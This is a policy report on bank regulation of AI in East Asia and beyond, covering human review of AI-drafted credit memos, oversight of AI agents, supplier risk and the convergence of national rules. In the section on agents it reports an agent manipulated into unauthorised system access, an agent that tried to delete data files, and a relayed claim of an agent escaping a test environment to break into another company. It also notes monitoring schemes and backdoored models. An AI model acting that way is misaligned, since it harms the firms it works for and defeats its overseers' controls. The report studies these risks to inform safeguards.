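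Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but less than a bank might hope. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced radiologists were both correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

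Two features of credit review probably make matters worse. Serious errors are rare, and people miss rare things more often. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reporting an error also creates work. In an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, Beck and colleagues (2025) found that people who had to correct the AI errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. A loan officer who must rewrite any memo he rejects has the same reason to accept a flawed one.

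The evidence on human review is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But the combination tended to beat both when people alone outperformed the AI. That favours using reviewers for judgments they are good at, such as whether a borrower's explanation is believable, and using software to compare the figures.

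There seems to be no published experiment in which loan officers check AI-drafted credit memos containing planted errors. Banks could run one cheaply, and regulators with sandboxes are well placed to ask for it.

### A thousand credit memos

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 credit memos and 30 of them are seriously wrong. One reviewer checks each memo against the accounts and catches 90% of the errors. Another skims the memos and catches 40%. For simplicity, neither rejects a sound memo.

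| | Careful reviewer | Skimming reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong memos caught | 27 | 12 |
| Wrong memos signed | 3 | 18 |
| All memos signed | 973 | 988 |
| Approval rate | 97.3% | 98.8% |

Both reviewers have met a rule that requires a signature, yet one has let through six times as many serious errors. The signature records that a person approved the memo, but it doesn't give that person more time or better information. The threat of blame may encourage some care, but an officer who has three minutes still can't fully check a memo that takes eighteen.

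The approval rates also differ by only 1.5 percentage points. The FSB's draft advises firms to investigate people who consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations without changing them. That is worth doing, but a good reviewer will also approve nearly everything when a tool is right 97% of the time.

Planted errors would distinguish a careful reviewer from a skimmer much better. If the bank added 20 memos with known mistakes to the pile, the careful reviewer would find about 18 and the skimmer about 8. The bank would have to remove those memos before anyone lent money based on them, and reviewers would need to know that such tests happen.

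If a careful check adds 15 minutes per memo, checking 1,000 memos takes the bank an extra 250 hours. At $60 an hour, that costs $15,000 and prevents 15 errors, so the check pays for itself if a serious error costs more than $1,000 on average, as it surely does for most business loans. The obstacle is that the extra hours reduce the time the tool was supposed to save.

A better model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an experiment with 181 recruiters, found that those given a higher-quality AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those given a worse one. Suppose the model improves until only 10 memos in 1,000 are wrong, but the careful reviewer relaxes and catches only 40% of them. The bank then signs 6 wrong memos, twice as many as before.

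A second AI model could help by checking the memos first. If it flags 90% of the wrong memos and 5% of the sound ones, the officer has about 76 memos to read closely. Roughly a third of those contain errors, so errors are no longer rare in what the officer reads. An officer who catches 90% of the flagged errors reads about a thirteenth of the memos and lets about 6 wrong ones through in total. This assumes the second model makes different mistakes from the first.

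### How agents change the question

A credit memo stays in a queue until somebody signs it, but an AI agent plans and carries out tasks, such as searching records, filling in forms and sending payments, so harm may occur before there is a finished document to review. The FSB warned in a draft that agents "pose a distinct challenge for human oversight" because staff may not notice a problem or be able to intervene quickly, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*.

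Agents can take hundreds of steps and go wrong at any of them. If an agent takes 200 steps and each is right 99.5% of the time, about 63% of its runs will contain at least one wrong step. Many of those mistakes will be harmless, but a reviewer who sees only the final result can't tell which. DIGIT reported that in one insurer's tests, people manipulated agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. An employee who read only the agents' final answers might not have noticed these attempts.

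The FSB's draft separated an agent's risk from the importance of its task. An agent that sorts documents may do unimportant work, but it can do serious damage if it has access to customer records. The draft suggested giving each agent its own identifier, limiting the systems it can reach, logging its intermediate steps, and defining which actions it must never take and which need approval.

For agents that handle money, the draft suggested requiring approval by one or two people for transactions above a set value. It also suggested recording every transaction and keeping agents from operating payment systems directly. A limit on each payment isn't enough, because an agent with a $10,000 limit can pay $45,000 in five instalments of $9,000. A bank also needs a daily limit on total payments, and preferably a limit for each recipient.

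The FSB's final version is stricter on approval. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must stop and get a person's permission, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The Chinese financial site JRJ, relaying a Reuters report, reported that the FSB strengthened this part because more firms plan to use agents. It also reported that earlier that year an OpenAI agent had left a controlled test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face.

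The FSB also dropped the draft's advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final version, it instead stressed that agents don't think as people do and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This was a good change. Rules for employees work partly because people fear dismissal and usually notice absurd instructions, and a bank can't count on either with an agent. Banks can still use the helpful parts of the comparison, such as a separate login, minimal permissions and a named supervisor, without treating agents as employees.

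### Singapore's checkpoints

On 3 July 2026 MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published a white paper on a framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). The framework uses checkpoints to verify and record an agent's proposed action before it is carried out (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). The paper's case studies involve companies such as OCBC, Ant Financial, Visa and Mastercard. Firms have applied the framework to client engagement, payments and treasury operations.

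Suppose a company's treasury agent proposes to move $3 million to cover a shortfall in another account. A checkpoint could test whether the company owns both accounts, whether the amount is within the agent's limit and whether the day's total is still acceptable. If the transfer passes, it goes ahead. Otherwise the software blocks it or sends it to a person. Most transfers would not need a person's approval, and the bank would have a record of all of them.

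A checkpoint like this can test only written limits, so a transfer of an acceptable amount to the wrong subsidiary would pass. The framework is also a non-binding industry proposal, which MAS has invited more firms to help develop.

Banks have to meet MAS's life cycle controls by October 2028, but MAS won't consult on further guidance for agents until 2027. A bank that designs its agent controls early may have to revise them, while one that waits for the consultation will have little time to build them. Starting with permissions and logs seems safest, since any later guidance is likely to call for both. The FSA reported that one Japanese firm is already building a platform to manage its agents' performance, costs, inventory and permissions together.

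### Limits on agents that manage clients' money

Ravi Menon, the former head of MAS and now chair of the Global Finance & Technology Network, argued on 17 November 2026 that banks and wealth managers must strictly limit AI agents' autonomy over clients' money (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). He said agents could bring investors large gains, but they make decisions and trade so quickly that existing safeguards may not contain the risks. A family office doesn't approve every trade its outside portfolio manager makes, and Menon saw no reason to give an agent looser boundaries than an experienced manager gets.

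His comparison supports giving an agent a mandate more than requiring approval of each trade. A client tells a human manager which assets to hold, how much risk to take and when to call, then checks the results. An agent could work under the same written terms, and software can enforce some of them more reliably than a contract can. For example, a trading system can reject an order that would breach a 5% limit on one company's shares, whereas a human manager might exceed the limit.

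An AI agent differs from a human manager in speed and scale. A human who misreads a mandate damages a few dozen portfolios over some weeks, while one agent design running 10,000 accounts could make the same mistake in all of them within hours. An agent's mandate therefore needs terms that a human's usually lacks, such as a maximum number of trades an hour and an automatic halt when many accounts trade in the same direction. Menon's minimum, that an agent's boundaries be no looser than a person's, seems right, but in these respects they should be tighter.

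### The cost of approving every step

There is a strong case against having a person approve every step an AI agent takes. If each approval takes 30 seconds and a job has 200 steps, the approvals take 100 minutes, which may be as long as doing the job by hand. By the hundredth approval the person has probably stopped reading, so the bank is spending staff time on approvals that no longer check anything.

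Banks have a commercial interest in this argument, but the FSB accepts much of it. Its draft acknowledged that watching agents in real time becomes less practical as their use spreads, and that another AI may have to help monitor their steps, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The article also says some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems. The GFMA (2026), a trade association for the world's large financial firms, urged the FSB to keep its practices proportionate and warned against turning them into prescriptive rules. It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that not adopting AI carries risks.

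A fraud-detection system that the FSB described in its draft suggests a workable compromise, in which people approve rules rather than individual decisions. A large international bank monitors over 80 million signals a day, too many for people to review. Its agent proposes fraud-detection rules, and the fraud team approves each one before it takes effect. The system contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% from the first half of one financial year to the first half of the next. The bank credits the system with only part of that fall, and the size of that part is unknown because there was no comparison group.

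The same approach would work for the 200-step agent. If only three of its steps are hard to reverse, such as sending money, changing a customer's record or issuing a refusal, a person could spend five minutes on each. The review would take 15 minutes instead of 100, and the reviewer would have time to read each step. The bank would have to be honest about which steps are hard to reverse, and it should expect its supervisor to ask for the list.

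## Banks' dependence on models built by other companies

A bank can decide which of an agent's steps need a person's approval, but it rarely controls the model that plans them. Most banks rent that model or receive it inside another company's software, and some notice that it has changed only when its answers look different. The regulators all hold the bank responsible for what it buys, but they differ on how much it must find out about a model it didn't build and whether anyone should supervise the model's developer.

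### Four ways to get a model

Many banks use a supplier's online service, which runs the model on the supplier's computers. The bank can see its questions, the answers and any documents the supplier publishes, but it can't inspect the model. The supplier decides when to replace the model, though many suppliers let customers request a dated version, which stays the same until the supplier retires it.

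A bank has more control over its data when a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon runs a private copy of the model in an environment only the bank can reach. The bank can choose the country where the model runs, limit access and keep its own logs. It pays to use the model but never receives the parameters, so the model is still closed.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters for anyone to download. A bank that runs a copy on its own servers sends no customer data outside, and no other company can change the model without warning. Its engineers can also examine the model's internal workings, which no online service allows, but they usually can't see the training data.

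Hardware limits which models a bank can run itself. One bank in Hong Kong's first sandbox cohort used a model with 32 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 64 gigabytes, which fits on one AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs 25 such chips at the same precision. A small bank can probably afford one chip but not 25.

The hardest case to manage is AI built into another product. A bank might buy complaint-handling software, and a year later the vendor adds a feature that summarises each complaint with a model rented from another company. The bank has no contract with that company and may not know its name.

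| Route | What the bank can inspect | Who decides when the model changes | Where customer data goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | Answers and the supplier's documents | The supplier, though the bank can often delay it | The supplier's servers |
| Private cloud copy | The same, plus the bank's own access logs | The supplier, usually with more notice | A cloud region the bank chooses |
| Open-weight model run in-house | The parameters, but seldom the training data | The bank | Nowhere outside the bank |
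| AI inside another product | Often only the finished result | The vendor or the vendor's supplier | Wherever the vendor sends it |

A bank can see more of how a model works if it uses an open-source model rather than a closed one, but this can also bring more duties. Taiwan's FSC treats an open-source model that a bank has trained further as the bank's own development. The bank should then write a report explaining how the system works and plan how supervisors would get access to it. A bank that rents a closed model and only writes prompts for it avoids most of these duties.

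The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a different test from Taiwan's. A company that adapts a general-purpose model normally counts as its maker only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Training on 1,000 money-laundering narratives would use far less. The European test seems better, because Taiwan's gives banks a reason to prefer models they can't inspect.

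### Singapore and Taiwan on suppliers

In its November 2025 draft, MAS proposed that banks apply controls to third-party AI when they adopt, further develop and deploy a system, in proportion to the system's risk. According to Mondaq, these controls would include examining the supply chain, planning for the supplier's failure and watching for overreliance on one company. Banks would also update their contracts with terms such as a right to audit the supplier and notice when the supplier introduces AI. MAS's outsourcing rules, some of which are binding notices, also apply.

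The draft's most useful idea is compensatory testing, in which the bank runs its own tests to make up for information the supplier won't give. Suppose a supplier doesn't say how well its model handles Malay. The bank could take 300 real Malay questions from its call-centre records, have staff write the correct answers, and put the questions to the model. If the model gets all 300 right, the bank can be about 95% confident that the error rate on such questions is below 1%.

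A bank's tests won't show whether the developer had the right to use its training data, or whether somebody tampered with the model so that a rare phrase makes it misbehave. ASIFMA asked how MAS would decide that a disclosure was "inadequate", particularly for open-source models and ready-made software. A workable answer would separate gaps in performance information, which a bank can fill by testing, from gaps that only the supplier can fill. For the second kind, the bank needs a promise in the contract, or it should keep the model away from important decisions.

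Taiwan's FSC lists six measures for supervising suppliers:

- check the supplier's knowledge and experience, and how far the bank already depends on it
- sign a written contract that covers the scope of the work, the supplier's responsibilities and the bank's recourse if targets are missed
- agree on encryption, secure storage and what happens to customer data when the service ends
- settle the terms for subcontracting, who is responsible for what, and how to move data or systems elsewhere
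- require the supplier to keep records of its work
- follow the existing outsourcing rules where they apply

The FSC also suggests that a bank identify the risks it can monitor itself and assign the rest to the supplier by contract. A foreign group's branch in Taiwan may follow the group's own rules for AI that the group supplies. According to *Banking Regulation 2025* (Huang, Hsiung and Huang, 2025), firms are advised to follow the guidelines if their industry association has no AI rules.

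When a bank can't see how a supplier trained its generative AI, Taiwan's FSC relies on staff to prevent its output from being unfair to customers. But Gaudeul's experiment suggests that reviewers are poor at spotting bias. A bank in Taiwan would do better to use Singapore's idea of testing the model on matched pairs of applicants.

The guidelines are firmer about data. Staff must not enter customer information into generative AI unless suitable controls are in place or the customer has agreed to its disclosure. The FSC lists a closed deployment as one such control, which favours a private cloud copy of a model or an in-house model.

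### Filing, outsourcing and cloud rules elsewhere

According to 经济参考报, banks in mainland China can use an outside generative model only if it has been filed with the cyberspace authorities. Before filing, the developer tests the model using a set of at least 2,000 questions, mostly to check whether it produces illegal or harmful content. A filing is therefore little evidence that the model can read a balance sheet. The requirement also limits banks' choice of supplier, since none of the leading American models appears to have been filed.

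Hong Kong and Japan mostly apply their existing outsourcing rules. The HKMA's 2019 AI principles tell banks to investigate vendors and review them periodically. Its older outsourcing guidance expects banks to discuss important arrangements with it in advance and to keep their data accessible to the regulator. Japan's Banking Act requires banks to ensure that their contractors do their work properly. These rules suit data centres better than language models, because a contractor can follow every security instruction and still supply a model that gives worse answers than it did last month.

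South Korea attaches conditions to its exemptions from network separation. A bank that uses a cloud service must also grade the importance of the work, have the supplier's security evaluated and prepare a plan for interruptions. The country's AI act requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, so officials have someone to contact when a supplier has no Korean office.

The EU also places duties on model suppliers. Since August 2025, companies that make general-purpose models have had to document them, give technical information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless their models are among the most powerful.

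A separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It prescribes terms for their technology contracts and requires firms to keep a register of those contracts. The European supervisory authorities can also designate a technology supplier as critical, inspect it and issue recommendations. If the supplier doesn't cooperate, the authorities can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

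American agencies issued joint guidance in June 2023 on banks' relationships with suppliers, from planning and vetting through the contract and monitoring to the end of the service. A 1962 law also lets the agencies examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but it is unclear how far that law applies to a company that only supplies a general-purpose model.

### Regulate the bank, or the supplier too?

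A regulator that deals only with banks can use powers it already has. It also avoids having to inspect foreign suppliers, which would be hard for an official in Taipei if the supplier is a California company that earns a tiny share of its revenue from Taiwanese banks. Inspecting suppliers might also make banks less careful, because a busy risk team may skip testing a model on the bank's own loan files if it knows the authorities have examined the model.

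Small banks have the best reason to want regulators to supervise suppliers as well as banks, because they sign the supplier's standard terms and can't demand an audit. Supervising only banks also duplicates work. If 50 banks each spend 20 days checking the same model's security documents, they use 1,000 working days to learn the same thing. And no bank can see how many others depend on its supplier, so each may sensibly pick the best one and all end up relying on a single company.

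The dispute is over whether banks can get what they need by contract. They can always test whether a model suits their own customers, whatever the supplier says. Only the largest banks can get suppliers to disclose details about training data, security and plans for a failure. So it seems right to leave banks responsible for judging whether a model suits their use, and to let a public authority require the other information from the few suppliers on which many banks depend.

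The EU comes closest to this. The first list of critical suppliers under DORA, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which are known mainly for their models. A bank that uses their models through a listed cloud company gets some protection against outages, but not against bad answers from the models.

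### ASIFMA's objection to the Singapore draft

ASIFMA argued that banks have no control over some third-party AI. The draft guidelines covered AI that a bank buys, AI that a supplier uses in its own work, and services to which a supplier adds AI later. Since most suppliers will soon use AI somewhere, nearly all of a bank's contracts could fall under the guidelines. A bank can't test or monitor a model that it didn't choose or configure and that runs entirely inside another company's systems. Most of ASIFMA's members therefore wanted the guidelines to cover only AI that the bank buys.

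As a fallback, ASIFMA suggested that MAS divide duties according to whether the AI runs on the bank's premises, on a rented platform or as finished software. It also suggested accepting suppliers' certificates as assurance, and limiting the third-party paragraph to high-impact services and those sold explicitly as AI tools for advice or customer contact. ASIFMA complained that suppliers often change products without telling anyone, so it wanted notification rules to focus on general-purpose model companies with which a bank has a direct contract.

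The objection is convincing for controls that require access to the model. A bank can't review the training data behind its law firm's translation software, and asking 400 suppliers to describe their use of AI office assistants would produce a large volume of answers that nobody would read. ASIFMA also pointed out that outsourcing rules already require banks to assess how much damage each arrangement could do, so a separate AI test would duplicate that work.

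ASIFMA's proposal is less convincing for suppliers that deal with the bank's customers. Suppose a bank hires a debt-collection agency, and the agency starts using an AI voice to call borrowers. The bank didn't buy or configure the AI, but its borrowers may hear false threats made in its name. The bank can rate the impact of those calls without seeing the model, and it can listen to a sample of them. Limiting the rules to procured AI would exclude this case, and a test based on how a product is sold would let the vendor's marketing determine whether the rules apply. ASIFMA's high-impact category, the best part of its proposal, would probably cover the agency.

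The final guidelines reject the narrower scope that ASIFMA sought, since they make a bank accountable even for AI that third parties operate, as CNA reported. But MAS lets each firm decide how best to meet its expectations, as Tan reported, so a bank could plausibly answer for the debt-collection calls through contract terms and sampling rather than by running every control itself.

MAS's draft placed third-party AI among the life cycle controls. If MAS kept it there, banks have until 7 October 2028 to comply, the date Digital Policy Alert gives for those controls. They should start renegotiating supplier contracts earlier, because suppliers have little reason to accept new terms halfway through an agreement.

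### A supplier replaces the model overnight

Suppose a bank's customer assistant uses a supplier's online service to answer questions about fees and loan terms, and the supplier replaces the model without renaming the service.

Such changes can matter a great deal. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. Those versions are long out of date, and identifying prime numbers is a poor stand-in for banking tasks. But in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering.

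On Wednesday morning the bank runs its standard test of 500 questions. The old model got 490 right and the new one gets 485. The score drops by only five, but the results change on 19 questions, because the new model corrects seven of the old mistakes and makes 12 new ones. One of the new mistakes is about the early-repayment charge.

Twelve answers need attention before more customers rely on them. The bank should ask those questions several times and then correct the prompts, return to the old version or switch the assistant off. The 12 to 7 split doesn't show that the new model is worse overall, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time.

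A bank whose supplier doesn't announce a change can detect it by running the full test every night, which costs very little. Testing only a random sample of 20 questions would save little money and would include at least one of the 12 broken answers only about 39% of the time.

The table sets out what the bank would have to do in each place. The Singapore row follows the draft's terms.

| Place | Know | Test | Record | Report |
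|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Changes, through a notice clause in the contract | The bank's own use and data, with extra tests where the supplier discloses too little | An updated inventory entry | Nothing for the change alone; MAS within an hour of discovering a severe and widespread malfunction |
| Hong Kong | What the vendor changed | Validation, then continued monitoring | Logs and documents that an auditor can follow | The HKMA, if a significant incident results |
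| Taiwan | Past, current and planned versions | Whether the output still fits its purpose | The model list and the supplier's work records | Nothing for the change alone; data leaks through existing channels |
| Japan | Whatever the contract provides | The firm decides | The firm decides | System failures, under general banking rules |
| South Korea | Whether the exemption covers the new version | Its security risk | The assessment, plus statutory records for high-impact AI | Korea's FSC, for written confirmation or a new designation |
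| Mainland China | Whether the supplier has filed the new model | Performance, security and compliance | The change, in the bank's list of AI uses | Unclear whether a new version needs a fresh report to the NFRA |
| European Union | The maker's updated documents and notice of important changes | The change, before it takes effect | The change and who approved it | Major incidents, within 24 hours of noticing them |
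| United States | Whatever the contract provides | In proportion to risk | Monitoring of the supplier | Serious computer incidents, within 36 hours |

South Korea is the only place where replacing a model may itself need a regulator's clearance. If a vendor changes a model without notice, a Korean bank could end up using one that its exemption doesn't cover. The problem is milder in mainland China, where the bank has to confirm the model's filing.

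One contract can meet most of the requirements in the table. It would fix the model's version, require perhaps 60 days' notice of a replacement, let the bank test the old and new versions side by side, and let it return to the old one for a time. These terms give the bank time to prepare for a change but can't prevent it, because the supplier will eventually retire the old version.

### A few foreign suppliers

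The best figures on concentration among AI suppliers come from Britain. No East Asian regulator seems to have published comparable ones, though banks in the region buy from many of the same companies. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a third of financial firms' AI uses came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, and the three most common cloud suppliers made up 73% of the cloud suppliers named.

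Even those numbers probably understate how much banks depend on the same models. Two banks may buy chatbots from different vendors that both rent the same model, and their records will show different suppliers. An outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 disrupted British banks' apps along with many other services, and some of the affected companies didn't know they depended on it.

Taiwan's FSC asks each bank to judge concentration only in its own reliance on suppliers. DORA's registers are better suited to finding suppliers that many banks share, because the European authorities combine the registers and have used them to identify critical suppliers. MAS could do something similar if it collected the inventories its guidelines require and made banks name the model underneath each product.

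Besides outages, East Asian banks face the risk that a supplier may stop serving them. OpenAI began blocking direct access to its API from mainland China and Hong Kong in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate. A Chinese-owned bank in Singapore could therefore lose access to a model that other banks there still use.

### Open-weight and shared models

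Open-weight models are the most practical alternative. In 2025 OCBC, one of Singapore's three big banks, was running about 30 internal tools on them, including Google's Gemma for summaries and Alibaba's Qwen for code. Google and Alibaba cannot withdraw the copies OCBC already has, though they can stop publishing new models.

Some of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese, which worries governments and banks elsewhere. Several large Korean banks blocked access to the Chinese service DeepSeek in February 2025. The concern is well founded for the online service, which sends users' questions to servers in China. A downloaded copy that runs on the bank's own machines with no outside connection doesn't pose the same risk. It could still have hidden behaviour or give slanted answers, which the bank can partly test for.

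Banks can also share the cost. In December 2024, Korea's FSC announced plans for a platform that would offer financial firms selected open-source models and Korean financial data. In Taiwan, a group of financial institutions has been working on a language model for the industry. In mainland China, the NFRA is pushing large banks to share computing power with smaller ones.

A shared domestic model makes banks somewhat less dependent on foreign companies but creates a common point of failure. If 16 banks draft credit memos with one industry model that misreads a certain kind of lease, all 16 will misjudge the same borrowers. The NFRA's worry about tools that push banks towards the same decisions applies as much to this model as to a popular American one. A shared set of test questions would carry less of this risk and help small banks nearly as much.

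Running a model in-house also leaves a bank dependent on whoever makes the chips. Recent tenders in mainland China show banks trying to manage this dependence. According to 经济参考报, rural commercial banks in Jiangsu bought 22 sets of AI equipment that work with Nvidia's CUDA software and 18 that work with CANN, Huawei's equivalent. The Shandong branch of Postal Savings Bank sought bids to move its AI platform to domestic technology. Keeping two kinds of equipment costs more because engineers have to adapt and test each model twice, but it lets a bank keep working if it loses access to one of them.

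Most banks can't afford a backup for every model, and they don't need one. If the document assistant fails, staff can search the manuals for a day, but a bank that uses a model to screen payments for fraud can't wait that long. For the few uses like that, it could keep a smaller open-weight model on its own servers and run the nightly test on both models, so it would know before an outage how much accuracy it would lose by switching.

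## How far national rules are converging

A bank that has tested its models and arranged a backup still has to satisfy a different regulator in each place where it operates. If national rules are converging, compliance should cost less, but rules can converge in three ways. Regulators may adopt a shared vocabulary, so that risk officers in Taipei and Singapore mean the same thing by "risk assessment". They may adopt shared requirements, so that both officers have to do the same things. Or they may practise mutual acceptance, where one regulator accepts work the bank has already done for another. The evidence is strong for shared vocabulary and patchy for shared requirements, and there is hardly any for mutual acceptance.

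### The FSB's 12 practices

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) now contains most of the shared vocabulary. The draft came out on 10 June and the final report on 15 October. The draft offered a "menu" of 12 practices for financial institutions of all kinds, four for the whole organisation and eight for individual AI uses. The right-hand column of the table applies each practice to a chatbot that answers customers' questions.

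| FSB practice | What a bank might do for a customer chatbot |
|---|---|
| Strategic direction and oversight | Directors decide which subjects a chatbot may discuss |
| Governance and accountability | A named executive owns it |
| AI risk management | It has an entry in the bank's inventory |
| Organisational adaptability | Staff study its mistakes and update the controls |
| Risk assessment | The bank grades it before launch, and again when it gains a function |
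| Technology selection | The bank asks whether a plain search page would do |
| Data governance | Somebody removes old fee schedules from its database |
| Explainability and transparency | Customers know it is AI and can see its sources |
| Performance management | The bank repeats a standard test |
| Human oversight | Staff can take over a conversation |
| Cyber security | Testers try to make it reveal another customer's data |
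| Third-party risk management | The contract requires notice of model changes |

The FSB kept all 12 subjects in the final report. According to DIGIT, the revisions added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. The largest change was to the advice on agents, where the FSB tightened the guidance on human approval and dropped the suggestion to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It said it was responding to comments on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents and the particular risks they bring, The Express Tribune reported.

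The practices are voluntary. The FSB wrote in the draft that it did not intend to create an international standard, and that a bank which adopts the practices must still obey local law. GFMA was worried about prescriptive rules, and didn't want regulators to copy the case studies into such rules. This fear was reasonable, since one case study in the draft describes banks that "certify" an AI agent for use within set limits and record its status in their inventory. A supervisor who has read it may ask other banks why they don't do the same.

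### Why a voluntary text has influence

Bank supervisors wrote the practices. The FSB (2026) announced the draft with a statement from Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, who led the work. The draft cites MAS, the HKMA and Japan's FSA as regulators that stress good governance of AI, and it uses Singapore's Project MindForge and Hong Kong's sandbox as examples of cooperation with industry. MAS issued its own guidelines eight days before the FSB's final report.

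The resemblance between the FSB's practices and Singapore's guidelines is weak evidence that regulators reached the same conclusions independently, because some of the same people worked on both. It is better evidence that Singapore's approach is spreading, since regulators in Europe and the Americas now have a text that draws on it.

The FSB also "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to the practices. Linklaters highlighted this request in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, and a supervisor can easily ask about it at the next inspection. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expects the practices to influence supervision of banks that work in several countries, and advises those banks to compare their governance with the FSB's list and keep a central inventory of AI uses. Law firms sell this kind of advice,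 but it is sensible here because a global bank needs one group policy, and a list that many of its supervisors helped to write is the obvious starting point.

Taiwan belongs to neither the FSB nor the Basel Committee, but its FSC has arrived at principles similar to those of FSB members. Regulators can apparently adopt the same terms without belonging to these bodies.

### What the Basel Committee has done

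The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision could do more than the FSB to make requirements uniform. It writes the international standards for banks, including capital rules. These standards have no legal force of their own, but the committee's members promise to adopt them in national rules, and the committee checks whether they have.

The Basel Committee doesn't seem to have written a standard specifically for AI. In the June draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) cited Basel documents from 2021 and 2025 on operational resilience, operational risk and third-party risk, which apply to AI as to any other technology. For guidance specific to AI, the FSB cited its own work and that of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, which in May 2026 published a toolkit for supervising AI.

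The Basel Committee's promises in 2026 were modest. *Comité de Basileia reforça vigilância sobre inteligência artificial e risco das criptomoedas* (Alves, 2026) reported that the committee met in Indonesia on 28 and 29 September and stepped up its vigilance on AI. On 18 November it reaffirmed information security and third-party risk as priorities and agreed to a public consultation on liquidity, according to AiSeek's *Basel Committee Agrees to Targeted Consultation on Liquidity Principles* (2026).

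A detailed Basel standard on AI looks unlikely soon. The Federal Reserve is a member of the Basel Committee, and its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said in July that she was working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation, including AI (Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*). Her view has support in East Asia, where Japan's FSA also warns banks about the risk of holding back on AI. Regulators could therefore converge on lighter rules as well as stricter ones.

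### Same words, different duties

The clearest shared requirements concern responsibility and disclosure. All eight regimes hold a bank responsible for AI it buys, though the EU also gives the maker duties. Most also expect a bank to tell customers when they are dealing with AI. The EU and South Korea require this by statute, Hong Kong asks for it in guidance, and Japan's FSA gives it as an example of good practice. Disclosure probably spread quickly because a bank can add a notice to a chat window with little work.

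National rules differ more on requirements that are more burdensome for banks. Singapore and mainland China expect a bank to list all its AI uses, while the EU's AI Act imposes no such general duty. Only South Korea requires a bank to get an exemption from its financial regulator before connecting an outside model to internal systems. Only mainland China's banking regulator flatly bans training generative models on customers' personal data.

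Even similar terms differ in meaning. In the FSB's draft, "materiality" means how important an AI use is to the bank's survival, its critical operations and its legal obligations, and "risk" means the harm the use could do. An agent that files documents may have low materiality and high risk. MAS's term "risk materiality" combines impact, complexity and reliance into one grade. A group that reports "low materiality" to both its head office and MAS could be making two different claims.

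The EU and China's NFRA define "high-risk" differently. The EU definition covers credit scoring of individuals but not credit memos about companies. The NFRA's list covers credit approval of any kind, as well as asset valuation and movements of funds. A bank that uses the EU definition to decide which tools to report to the NFRA will leave out most of what the regulator wants to see.

### What keeps the rules apart

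Those who think national rules are converging can cite a 2021 comparison in which Korea's FSC found AI rules for finance largely similar in content across countries. On this view, it matters little whether the rules are legally binding, because a well-run bank will test its chatbot under either a statute or a circular.

National rules are converging mostly in what they lead banks to build, and less in what they lead banks to do when money is short. If a bank can afford only one of the records that South Korea's AI act requires for high-impact systems and a voluntary improvement suggested in Taiwan, it will pay for the records. Legal force also determines what a customer or regulator can do afterwards. Unlike the American agencies, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) can hold a bank's departure from its guidance against the bank.

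Data location rules are a harder obstacle because a bank can't remove them by writing a better policy. Mainland China's privacy law requires operators of critical infrastructure, which can include large banks, to store personal information in the country. In South Korea, an exemption may allow only pseudonymised data to reach an outside model. In Japan, the limits on sending personal data abroad depend mainly on where the AI company is. A banking group that operates across these markets will therefore need to store customer conversations for testing in several databases instead of one.

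The timetables also differ. If a bank's board approves a group AI policy in January 2027, by the end of 2028 the bank will have to take account of Korea's plan for replacing network separation, MAS's consultation on agents, both MAS deadlines and the start of the EU's high-risk duties.

This obstacle will outlast the current deadlines, because some regulator will have started revising its rules again by the time the last one arrives. A bank should expect to update the policy at least once a year to keep it from going out of date in some jurisdictions.

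### Can a bank reuse its group's governance?

International banks want mutual acceptance more than identical rules. To that end, ASIFMA asked MAS to accept a parent company's framework, a head-office inventory and committees based elsewhere.

MAS's draft guidelines already accepted a foreign bank's use of its parent's framework, and the flexibility in the final version gives the bank good reason to use its group's documents in Singapore instead of writing new ones. The final guidelines don't settle whether a committee in London is enough, and a bank that relies on one should raise this with MAS before October 2027.

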